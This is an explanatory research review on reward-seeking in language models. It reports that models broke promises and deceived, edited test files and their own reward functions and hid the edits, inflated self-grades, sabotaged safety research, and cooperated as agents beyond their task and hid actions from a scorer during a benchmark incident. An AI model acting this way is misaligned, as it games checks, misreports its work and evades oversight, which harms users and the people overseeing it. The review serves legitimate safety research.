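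The models' reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had also been trained on documents about a fictional EU regulation favoring comprehensions. When it had to write some code, it reasoned that leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. Similarly, a model that doesn't seek reward could learn that the grader rewards comprehensions, reasonably infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a summary for OpenAI's research blog, mentions another possibility, that training on thousands of documents about comprehensions simply makes them more salient to the model.

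The remedy is to teach each copy of the model that the grader and users prefer opposite styles. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer for-loops, and the other learns the reverse. Both copies' training text then mentions the two styles equally often, and a model that aims to serve users has been taught which style they prefer.

### The parties, the styles and the documents

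Højmark and colleagues wrote about four "authorities" whose wishes a model might follow:

- OpenAI's automated code grader, which scores answers during reinforcement learning
- the worldwide community of programmers who use language models
- OpenAI's leadership, which stands for the developer
- EU law, in the form of an invented Digital Code Clarity Act

EU law serves as a control, because a model has no special reason to think about it while writing code.

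The preferences concern three choices of Python style: whether to use comprehensions or for-loops, whether to use single or double quotes, and whether to catch errors and return a fallback value or let the program fail. For example, given an empty list, the median function could return nothing or stop with an error. Højmark and colleagues chose these features because they regard neither option as the correct one.

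There are 24 fictional worlds, one for each combination of four authorities and six possible preferences. A language model expanded each world into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, with roughly 10 million tokens in total. The researchers finetuned each copy of the model on the documents from two worlds, about 20 million tokens, in a single pass. They closely matched the token counts so that no copy trained more on one authority than the other.

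In one document, a script for a training video, an engineer explains that code with consistent comprehensions passes 96 percent of the grader's quality checks. In another, a vice-president tells a company meeting that leadership requires double quotes in all code. The researchers tried to describe only what each authority wants, not how language models respond, so that a model couldn't act out a description of itself, as Haiku may have done.

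They didn't avoid this completely. In the meeting transcript, customers praise the consistent quotation marks in code that OpenAI's products write. But a model that imitated this passage would side with leadership, so imitation can't explain a tendency to side with the grader.

In early experiments, models could answer questions about the invented preferences but often didn't use them when writing code. Højmark and colleagues made the beliefs more prominent by dropping two standard precautions: a marker at the start of each document and ordinary text mixed in with the documents.

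### Measuring the gap

Take one style, such as comprehensions. Let $p_G$ be the share of answers in that style from the copy that believes the grader prefers it, and $p_D$ the share from the copy that believes the opposing authority prefers it. The simplest measure is the difference between the two rates:

$$p_G - p_D$$

This difference has little room to grow if a model already uses comprehensions almost always or almost never. The main results therefore use log-odds:

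$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_G}{1-p_G} - \ln\frac{p_D}{1-p_D}$$

A rise from 50 to 75 percent triples the odds, and so does a rise from 90 to about 96 percent, so each adds about 1.1 to the gap. Højmark and colleagues smooth the rates slightly because a rate of exactly 0 or 100 percent would make the gap infinite.

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the other authority, and a negative gap means the opposite. A gap of zero is ambiguous because the model may ignore both authorities, or both may influence it strongly and equally.

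### A check on models with known aims

To test whether the gap reveals whom a model optimizes for, Højmark and colleagues built three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. For each, they put the original model in workspaces full of conflicting requests and told it to act for the chosen authority. They kept the runs in which it did so, had the model rewrite its reasoning to present pleasing the authority as its own goal, and finetuned it on the result. They then asked the finished models whom they optimized for. The grader-pleasing model named the grader on 99 percent of questions, the leadership-pleasing model named leadership on 94 percent, and the user-pleasing model named users on 82 percent.

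The contrastive documents identified all three aims on a set of 100 short Python problems, such as returning the names in a list that start with A. When the documents described the grader and users as having opposite preferences about comprehensions, the grader-pleasing model's rates of using them differed by 81 percentage points, in the direction the grader preferred.

The method worked less well on three longer evaluations. One used multi-step programming exercises, one combined coding with an ethical dilemma, and one required the model to break a promise to finish its task. The method still correctly identified the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models. But on average across the three styles, the user-pleasing model sided slightly with the grader against users in all three evaluations.

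Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to the model organism rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader over users on all four evaluations, so training had to reverse that preference. This model had also learned its role least well, and more training data had reduced the preference for the grader in earlier versions. Compared with the original model, its preference shifted toward users on every evaluation.

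So the method detected the direction in which training had pushed the model, but the final gaps alone would have pointed to the wrong authority on the longer tasks. A single positive gap is therefore weak evidence that a model cares most about its grader. The gap could also arise because the grader's documents are more believable. Comparing two versions of the same model is more reliable because both are given the same documents.

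### The grader's influence over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues made this kind of comparison with four checkpoints of o3, taken from early to late in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and with no safety training. The four authorities make six pairs, and each pair was tested in three styles and two directions, which required 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint, or 144 in all.

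They tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations, including the four they had used for the model organisms. In the other ten, the model wrote a small piece of Python while facing a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report or disable an oversight monitor. For this part of the study, they ignored the model's decision and scored only the style of its code.

On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew against all three other authorities. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

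| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Broken promises | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical dilemmas | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Multi-step exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The increase is clear on average but not on every task. On the ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. Across the ten added evaluations, 20 of the 30 comparisons with the grader had a probability above 0.95.

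These probabilities account for the limited number of answers but not for differences between finetuning runs, since the researchers trained each copy only once. They also finetuned a smaller model five times on reshuffled documents, and its rates stayed within six percentage points of each other. Any two of the five document sets shared more than 80 percent of their documents, so the real variation between runs is probably larger. That variation is still unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the three comparisons with the grader used separate finetuned copies and all showed changes in the same direction.

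### Sensitivity to the grader or better use of the documents

The average gap changed less for pairs that didn't include the grader. The probability that the gap increased was 0.623 for users against leadership, 0.980 for users against EU law, and 0.835 for leadership against EU law. Højmark and colleagues conclude that training made o3 more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general.

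The controls support this less strongly than they seem to, because a gap is the difference between two influences and can grow when both increase. Suppose the grader's influence at the early checkpoint is 2 and the influence of users and leadership is 1 each. If later checkpoints make twice as much use of everything in the documents, their influences become 4, 2 and 2. The gap between the grader and users grows from 1 to 2, while the gap between users and leadership stays at zero. A general improvement in using the documents could therefore look like a change specific to the grader.

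Some evidence points to such an improvement. All the checkpoints could state the grader's invented preferences when asked, but the late checkpoint mentioned them more often while working. On the ten added evaluations, among answers with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned these preferences rose from about 1 to 11 percent.

To control for better recall, Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled at least one authority's preference and confused none. The average gap still grew in all three comparisons with the grader, each with a probability of at least 0.997. This is good evidence that better recall isn't the whole explanation. But the filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten added evaluations, so these averages cover only seven or eight of the 14 evaluations.

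On the original four evaluations, the models reasoned almost entirely about the grader's preference and hardly ever mentioned anyone else's. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint remembers that the grader rewards single quotes and uses them, without mentioning that leadership prefers double quotes. This partly reopens the problem of belief transfer, because a model that remembers only what the grader likes isn't knowingly choosing the grader over anyone and may assume that everybody likes single quotes.

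Some of the increase may therefore reflect how readily o3 reasons about graders, which would fit the rise in grader awareness that Anthropic found in Mythos 5. If such reasoning changes the code, the model still counts as reward-seeking under Højmark and colleagues' definition, though this is a milder form than knowingly acting against the developer's wishes.

They also suggest setting the grader against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, but haven't run this test. A better programmer might associate code more closely with graders than with company executives, but PEP 8 is at least as closely associated with code as graders are.

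### When the belief concerns honesty

Højmark and colleagues also wrote documents about a more serious conflict, in which a rule prevents an AI agent from completing its task. In one version, the grader rewards agents that secretly break the rule to complete the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants them to admit failure. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while leadership wants the task completed.

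They then used the promise-breaking evaluation. The model needs a file-editing tool to complete a coding task, but can get the necessary access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and then broke it.

| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in points | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
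| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The belief that the grader rewards completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 at the late checkpoint and by about 2 at the early one. At the late checkpoint, the odds were 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, under this belief and 0.09/0.91, or about 0.10, under the other. Their natural logarithms are 1.90 and −2.31, which differ by 4.2. At the early checkpoint, the odds were 0.67 and 0.32, with logarithms of −0.41 and −1.15, which differ by about 0.7.

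The 87 percent figure is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises, which it already did most of the time. The large change came from the opposite belief, that the grader rewards honesty. The model then kept its promise even though the documents described leadership as wanting the task done. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest.

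In a published late-checkpoint transcript, which was chosen for effect, the model recalls that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, works out that an honest report would fail the unit tests, and writes "This is explicit deception" before it makes the promise and breaks it. But it also excuses the deception by reasoning that, because the honest answer would fail the tests, this can't be the kind of evaluation where leadership's rule applies.

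In the Log Falsification test, changing the model's belief about the grader also had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large one on the late checkpoint.

The honesty documents are less neutral than those about coding style because they describe agents in situations much like the promise-breaking test. A model could be repeating conduct that succeeded in those documents. But both checkpoints were trained on the same ones, so this doesn't explain why the late checkpoint responded so much more strongly.

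### Models that learned to cheat

The o3 results come from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks graded by unit tests. Both models learned to pass the tests by editing the test files. One started from gpt-oss-120b and the other from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

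The table shows the gap in the grader's favor on the short Python problems, in percentage points, for the choice between comprehensions and for-loops.

| Model | Average over three opponents, original model | Average over three opponents, reward hacker | Against users, original model | Against users, reward hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 | 29 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 | 0 | 7 |

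Redwood's independent impression was that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly, which is consistent with the sizes of these changes. The gap also grew on most of the longer evaluations. The main exception was Kimi on the promise-breaking task, where it almost never used one of the three styles and the estimates were very uncertain.

Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes what appear to be the same two models. It reports that the cheating carried over to coding environments built differently from the training ones, that gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and that both models sought reward more often than before training.

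The invented documents never mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why the models started following the grader's preference about loops. gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have learned something broader, and another test gives a hint of what. Højmark and colleagues taught this reward-hacking model a single preference held by users, then asked about it in an ordinary chat. In 24 percent of cases the model gave no usable answer because it tried to look for one in a code repository, on the web or in hidden instructions, none of which was available.

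These experiments compare each reward hacker with its original model, so they can't separate the effect of learning to cheat from the effect of reinforcement learning on coding in general. Separating them would require a third model, trained on the same tasks with tests it can't cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* used such a control for a different question, training some models in a version of its coding environment where none of the known hacks worked.

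### What else the finetuning may change

The measurements come from a finetuned copy, but the conclusions are about the original model, so they rely on the assumption that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. Some evidence suggests the documents changed more. Before finetuning on them, the three model organisms chose their own authority's preferred action in 67 to 72 percent of held-out conflicts. Afterwards, they did so in only 37 to 46 percent, which was still about three times as often as they chose either rival's preferred action.

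The gpt-oss-120b reward hacker also edited test files in only 2 percent of cases after finetuning on the documents, no more often than the ordinary model. It still cheated by writing special cases into its solution, and passed an impossible test 39 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the ordinary model. If the finetuning also weakens reward-seeking, the measured gaps would be too small. Højmark and colleagues did not compare the models before and after finetuning on a broad set of unrelated prompts.

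The beliefs may also be weaker than they appear. The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* did not prevent emergent misalignment, even though the models defended the documents' view of reward hacking when questioned directly, in related tasks and in debates, and judged their own hacked answers more favorably. After reinforcement learning taught them to hack, these models scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without the documents.

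*Shallow Beliefs* also found that documents could steer later learning more predictably when they created a new association than when they contradicted an old one. This is fairly reassuring for documents about whether OpenAI's executives prefer quotation marks or for-loops, since a model is unlikely to have strong existing beliefs about that, but less so for documents in which those executives favor secret rule-breaking, which are more likely to contradict what the model already believes. However, Højmark and colleagues need a belief to guide behavior only right after finetuning, not through a further round of training.

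The models rarely voiced suspicion that the information had been planted. Language-model judges screened about 80,000 answers for such suspicion, and the researchers read the ones that looked most suspicious. They found one case, in which a reward hacker wondered whether the grading rules were a "red herring". The judges could detect only doubts that a model put into words.

Weak recall is a more immediate problem. On the promise-breaking task, Kimi mentioned the invented preferences about error handling in only about 1 percent of answers, and its error handling hardly changed. A small gap on a complicated task may therefore mean that the model failed to recall the grader's preference, rather than that it was indifferent to it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, so a null result on a new model would be hard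 to interpret. Most of their tasks were also short, so the results may not carry over to agents that work on a project for days.

The method also can't separate terminal from instrumental reward-seeking. Researchers could try to separate them by having the documents describe a grader whose scores never affect training or deployment. An instrumental seeker would then have much less reason to please the grader, while a terminal seeker might still try.

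### How this bears on visible scores

These results are hard to explain if training gave o3 only a collection of habits, since the late checkpoint changed its coding style and its honesty after just reading about what the grader rewarded. They fit less well with Turner's expectation that training won't make reward a model's main aim, though his criteria for such an aim require the model to try to alter the reward signal, which o3 wasn't doing.

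They don't show that o3 had a motive to seek reward, because a model that knows how evaluations work but has no such motive might also adjust its answers in a setting that looks like a test.

The results also don't show what effect visible scores have. The grader's influence on o3 grew during reinforcement learning, but Højmark and colleagues did not vary whether the model could see scores, tests or grading rules in training. Redwood's models clearly had access to their test files, since they learned to edit them, but there were no matching models trained without that access. The increase in the grader's influence could have come from reading the tests, guessing what unseen tests would check, or strengthening ideas about graders that the models had picked up in pretraining.

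Researchers could help settle this by adding contrastive documents to the five-arm experiment proposed earlier. After training, they would make two copies of each model, use the documents to teach the copies opposite beliefs about the grader, and test both on new tasks with no score displayed. With three training runs per arm, one style and one opposing authority, this would take 30 finetuned copies. If the difference in behavior between the two copies were consistently larger for models that had seen true scores than for models that had not seen their scores, then seeing scores would have made the models more responsive to the grader, even when no score was visible. If the difference were equally large for models that had seen shuffled scores, then being reminded of a grader would be enough to produce this effect, whether or not the scores were informative.

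## Giving a model the chance to alter its own score

The o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues tested changed their code to suit a grader but did not tamper with the grader. The answer to Turner's first question about reward optimization is yes only if a model tries to influence the reward signal itself. Researchers can look for this by giving the model write access to the score or the code that computes it.

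If a model leaves the median function broken and changes its recorded score from 0 to 1, the user gains nothing. Tampering therefore looks like the clearest sign that a model seeks the score itself.

### What an edit can mean

A model can have other reasons to make the edit. If the user asked it to "get everything passing", it may treat changing the recorded result as part of the task. If the grading code fails a correct function, the model may be trying to fix an apparent bug. It may also treat a writable score file as a hint that someone wants the file changed, or imitate the scheming AIs described in its training data.

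Leaving the file alone is just as ambiguous. Honesty training or an expectation of getting caught could restrain a model that would otherwise raise its score. The model might also never open the file, or it might doubt that the score affects its training. That doubt could be correct, because an experimenter can supply a reward function that has no effect on training.

Testing the model with two kinds of grading bug would remove some of this ambiguity. In half the trials, the bug makes the grading code fail a correct median function, and in the other half, it makes the code pass a broken one. The prompt describes the bug and whether the function works, and lets the model edit both files. A model that seeks accurate grading repairs the grading code in every trial. A model that seeks only a working function for the user repairs the function when it is broken. A model that seeks a high score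 repairs the grading code when the bug lowers its score, but has no reason to edit either file when the bug raises it.

### From agreeing with users to editing the reward

*Sycophancy to subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) reported the experiment that started this line of work in language models. McKee-Reid and colleagues later adapted its tasks to compare single attempts with attempts made after the model had seen a score.

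Denison and colleagues trained a model on the earlier tasks in the series, from echoing a user's political views to falsifying a checklist. They used the last environment, where the model could edit its own reward function, only for testing and not for training.

The model edited its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent. In seven of those 45 trials, it also altered a file to hide the edit. In a published example, it made the function always return a perfect score of 100 and didn't tell the user.

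A model trained only to be helpful, without the curriculum, never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the rate of the model trained on the curriculum, it would have tampered about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference. But this control had no experience of the curriculum's environments. Comparing against a model trained in the same environments but rewarded for honest work would have shown whether the tampering came from learning to cheat or from practice with files and checklists.

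Denison and colleagues then tried to undo the effect. Training the model to be helpful, honest and harmless did not significantly change the rate of tampering. Training it not to be sycophantic reduced tampering substantially, though not to zero.

The reduction in tampering fits a general readiness to cheat somewhat better than it fits separate habits or a simple desire for reward. If flattering users and editing code had been separate habits, training against flattery should have left code editing unchanged. A model that simply wanted reward would also have had little reason to stop tampering, since it could drop the flattery that no longer earned reward and keep looking for other ways to score. However, a reward-seeking model might also have tampered less if it concluded from the retraining that its graders had become stricter.

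### Two readings of the same count

Denison and colleagues think it matters that their model tampered with its score at all, because they had rewarded only milder forms of cheating. They do not claim that the models of the time would tamper in realistic settings. They had told their model that it was in training, given it a private scratchpad for planning, and deliberately rewarded dishonesty.

Turner draws the opposite lesson from the same experiment. Anthropic had pushed a model step by step towards editing an obviously broken reward function, and the model almost never did it, as he would have predicted. He gives the count as 8 in about 33,000, which is much closer to Anthropic's figure for concealed tampering than to its total of 45. His argument works with either number, because even the higher rate is about 500 times smaller than the 70 percent his criteria require.

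The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts the experiment as part of a consistent but weak positive signal. It identifies the main uncertainty as whether models would behave this way under natural conditions, since the experiment has shown that they can.

The two readings are compatible, but a low overall rate is weaker evidence about motives than Turner's use of it suggests. A trial is evidence of what the model prefers only if the model noticed that it could raise its reward. If it noticed in 1 percent of trials, or about 328, the 45 edits would be 14 percent of its real opportunities, compared with 0.14 percent if it noticed in every trial. A count of edits should therefore come with a count of the trials in which the model read the reward code and understood it. The motive behind each edit matters too, and the reader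 who went through the published samples thought most of them weren't attempts to get more reward.

Rarity also matters less if training continues, because the updates can reinforce even a rare edit. If the training program samples eight answers per task, about one group in 90 will include an answer that edits the reward function. That answer gets a large positive advantage where honest work scores poorly. Denison and colleagues didn't train the model in the last environment, so this couldn't happen in their experiment.

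### When a model's own grade is its reward

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, did let training reinforce control of the score. ("Wireheading" is an older word for manipulating the measurement of reward, from experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through implanted electrodes.) They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. There were three conditions:

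- In the control condition, the model answered and an external measure of accuracy set the reward.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the self-grading condition, the model's grade was its reward.

Their mathematical argument explains what to expect. Let $a_w$ be the action of awarding oneself the top grade, which always earns 1, and let $a$ be an honest action, which earns at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$. After either one, the best possible future is to earn 1 at every later step, which is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ with a discount factor of $\gamma$. The future terms cancel, so

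$$Q^*(s,a_w) - Q^*(s,a) \;\ge\; 1 - r_{\text{task}} \;>\; 0$$

The optimal policy therefore always inflates its grade. Like the older results about delusion boxes, this result describes the policy that maximizes reward, which a trained model might not learn.

Llama came close on summarization, where its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured by word overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries but by only about 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75 percent of the arithmetic right.

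Only part of this inflation came from control over the reward. In the honest condition, grades on summaries were still about 0.55 too high, so the link between grade and reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. The honest condition also didn't train models to grade honestly, because its reward didn't depend on the grade.

The two self-evaluation conditions used the same prompt, so a model couldn't have learned from it whether its grade would count. The difference between the conditions must have come from the updates. When a high grade led to a high reward, the update made high grades more likely, whether or not the model had any belief about reward. The model successfully manipulated its score, but this gives no evidence that it wanted a high one. Researchers could test for a motive by telling the trained model that its next grade will be thrown away. A model that gave high grades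 out of habit would continue to do so, while one that inflated its grades for the reward would have less reason to.

### Hidden and observed reward in a gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small puzzles published in 2017, includes a simpler kind of tampering. As an agent moves around a grid, a program tracks an observed reward, which a training algorithm would use, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. In the tomato-watering puzzle, the agent should water plants, but it can also reach a bucket that makes every plant look watered. The observed reward then rises even though the plants are dry.

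Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these puzzles into text and gave them to four language models without further training. The table shows the average results for tomato watering, where the highest possible observed score is roughly 55 and the highest possible hidden score is roughly 15.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
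| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Çağatan and Zhao regard the gap for the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the bucket, but the models had no score to seek. The prompts they print contain the current grid, the model's last few observations and moves, and the four directions it can go. Çağatan and Zhao deliberately left out the goal and the reward for each step so that models wouldn't recognize the puzzles and imitate safe behavior. A model that walks to the bucket may therefore just be guessing what an unexplained symbol does.

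The low scores are also evidence against deliberate tampering. GPT-5-mini collected about a quarter of the available observed reward. A model that understood the bucket and was seeking the reward should have collected much more.

These scores were a poor guide to intentions in other puzzles too. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score in a puzzle about accepting shutdown, but only because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini was supposed to complete laps but stepped back and forth over one rewarded tile. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit, yet the model's observed reward (9.43) was lower than its hidden reward (12.66).

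To check whether stating the goal would help, they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, and its hidden reward in the boat race rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They emphasize that it still did worse than the Thinking model, which scored 48.42 without instructions. But the 31-point gain suggests that much of the Instruct model's failure came from not being told the goal.

To test the effect of further training, Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO on four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They didn't train on tomato watering. The two training puzzles with separate hidden scores were the boat race and Absent Supervisor, in which a shortcut lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. The table shows results for the two largest models. The figures after training are approximate, and the 14B runs ended before training had fully settled.

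| Puzzle and model | Observed before | Hidden before | Observed after | Hidden after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B (two of three runs) | −50 | −56 | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −63 | −63 | 40 | 25 |
| Boat race, 7B | −24 | −23 | 22 | 0 |
| Boat race, 14B | −35 | −29 | 22 | 0 |

Çağatan and Zhao write that training fails to improve the hidden reward and can make it worse. In these four cases the hidden reward improved considerably, but less than the observed reward, and a gap between the two opened or widened. The models settled on the shortcut or the back-and-forth movement before they had tried anything better. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this.

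The printed prompts contain no rewards, so the rewards seem to have affected these models only through the training updates. Training can therefore produce a gap between measured and intended performance in a model that has never seen its score. If an experiment finds such a gap after training on visible scores, researchers need a comparison arm with hidden scores before they can attribute the gap to visibility.

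### Cheating in a real evaluation

Agents that work with real software have more ways to learn about their graders. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as doing better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. The model sometimes tried to find hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

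METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

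METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. They show how much cheating can distort a measurement of ability, but not why the model cheated. METR focused on capabilities and notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### Looking for information about the scorer

A much larger incident occurred in July, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark with many agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts, including agents' reasoning about their scorer, for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

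The agents set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but from the benchmark's published description, they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained each answer. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed the agents wanted to steal answers.

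The investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It labeled learning about the scorer as the main motive for around 60 percent, and finding solutions or records as the main motive for roughly 30 percent. METR didn't have time to check these labels closely and warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent could want old records to learn how the scorer worked.

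The agents were wrong about the check. As far as METR understands, OpenAI hadn't included it, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had. They acted on what they believed about the scorer, just as the finetuned o3 copies wrote code to match the grader preferences described in invented documents.

Most of this incident is hard to explain innocently. An agent may want to know how its work will be scored without wanting the score, like the programmer who reads the tests before writing the median function. But the benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the task requires, and the agents on the message board had usually received one of these. On an impossible target, knowing more about the scorer could only help an agent pass without doing what the task asked. Many agents recognized that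 the attack was outside their task, and one wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents' reasoning about concealment also suggests that they were seeking reward rather than long-term influence. Whenever the investigators saw agents discuss altering the records of their own actions, the agents aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not a person. An agent with a long-term plan to gain influence would have had at least as much reason to worry about people reading those records.

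Other behavior is harder to explain as each agent seeking its own score. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own attempt, so that others could learn about the scorer. A reward-on-the-episode seeker, in Redwood's terms, shouldn't do this. In some cases the agent thought it had little to lose because it could no longer pass. One reasoned that "our own utility" might already be near zero. Another called off a risky test after estimating that it would help in less than 5 percent of cases and might endanger its own result in more than 20 percent. But some agents shared useful discoveries with no apparent benefit to themselves. One researcher suggested that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain settings, which the investigators had no mandate to examine.

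This evidence doesn't fully meet Turner's criteria. The agents tried to deceive the process that assigned their scores, as his third condition describes, but these were benchmark scores and not necessarily training rewards. The condition about choice wasn't met, because an agent with an impossible task can't choose to complete it and give up the score. The investigation didn't cover training, so it isn't known whether ordinary reinforcement learning produced the behavior. An unreleased internal model was responsible for most of the activity. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

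The agents may instead have been pursuing the task as they understood it. Their instructions said that they would fail if they used any other method, so they may have taken success to mean getting the scorer's approval. A controlled experiment could help distinguish this from seeking the score itself. Researchers would give agents impossible tasks in a sealed environment and tell half of them that a program will score the result, and the other half that nothing will be scored and a person only wants to know whether the task can be done. Agents that want to be useful should report in both cases that the task is impossible. If agents look for ways to fake success only when they expect a score, the score is more likely to be their motive, provided they believe what they have been told.

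## Choosing how to train when models can see the score

Reinforcement learning is badly suited to training agents to stop studying their scorer, because it can't reward a model for not pursuing reward. If a developer gives points for answers that show no interest in the scorer, a model that seeks points has an incentive to hide its interest.

### Why the pressure favors the grader

When a grader makes mistakes, training favors models that follow the grader over models that follow the task. Suppose a user asks for a median function that averages the two middle values, but the tests accept only the lower one. If a model notices the conflict and writes code that passes the tests anyway, the update reinforces following the grader over the user. As long as the model understands its grader, no task reinforces the opposite choice.

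A model with false beliefs about its grader is an exception. If it thinks the tests check for the lower value when they check for the average, it loses reward by trying to satisfy the grader. A developer could exploit this by describing graders falsely in training prompts. But a model can also learn to distrust the descriptions and work out the real rule, which would earn full reward.

This argument is based on incentives rather than measurement, though it fits the growth in the grader's influence that Højmark and colleagues measured during o3's training. It leaves developers two broad options. They can remove the conflicts by fixing the graders, or leave some in and try to change what the model learns from them.

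### When cheating spreads to other behavior

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known evidence that such conflicts can do wider damage. The researchers told a model about a few ways to pass unit tests without solving the task, either in synthetic documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. One trick ends the program with a success code before any test runs. Another makes a function meant to compute a median return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every check passes.

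Models that learned these tricks also misbehaved in situations unrelated to unit tests. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be better aligned than they were. Safety training on chat-style prompts removed the misbehavior in chat. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 70 percent of the original effect remained on some of MacDiarmid's agentic tests.

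Other researchers have had mixed success reproducing this. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the procedure at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models consistently learned to cheat but did not consistently become broadly misaligned. When the prompt contained hints, the runs they singled out as worst had overall misalignment scores of only 4.0 to 6.4 percent. With documents instead of hints, the highest score was 12.8 percent, and most of that came from one test, in which a trading assistant can invent a compliance violation by a human colleague to expand its own role. The model did so 65 percent of the time.

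Yudelson and Ivanov used no documents or hints and let their two models discover the cheats during training. Both models learned to cheat often, but their scores on MacDiarmid's six misalignment tests stayed at about zero. Finetuning on insecure code did make both models broadly misaligned, so they aren't immune to misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov think the documents may matter because they could teach a model to see reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character.

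So learning to cheat a grader doesn't by itself make a model malicious. The wider damage seems to depend on what the model associates with cheating, and a developer may be able to change that association.

### Giving permission to cheat

Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, and removes that instruction afterwards. Without the instruction, a model that hardcodes the three medians acts against the user's wishes, and the update reinforces doing so. The instruction doesn't fix the grader, but it makes hardcoding part of the request, so rewarding it no longer conflicts with what the user asked for.

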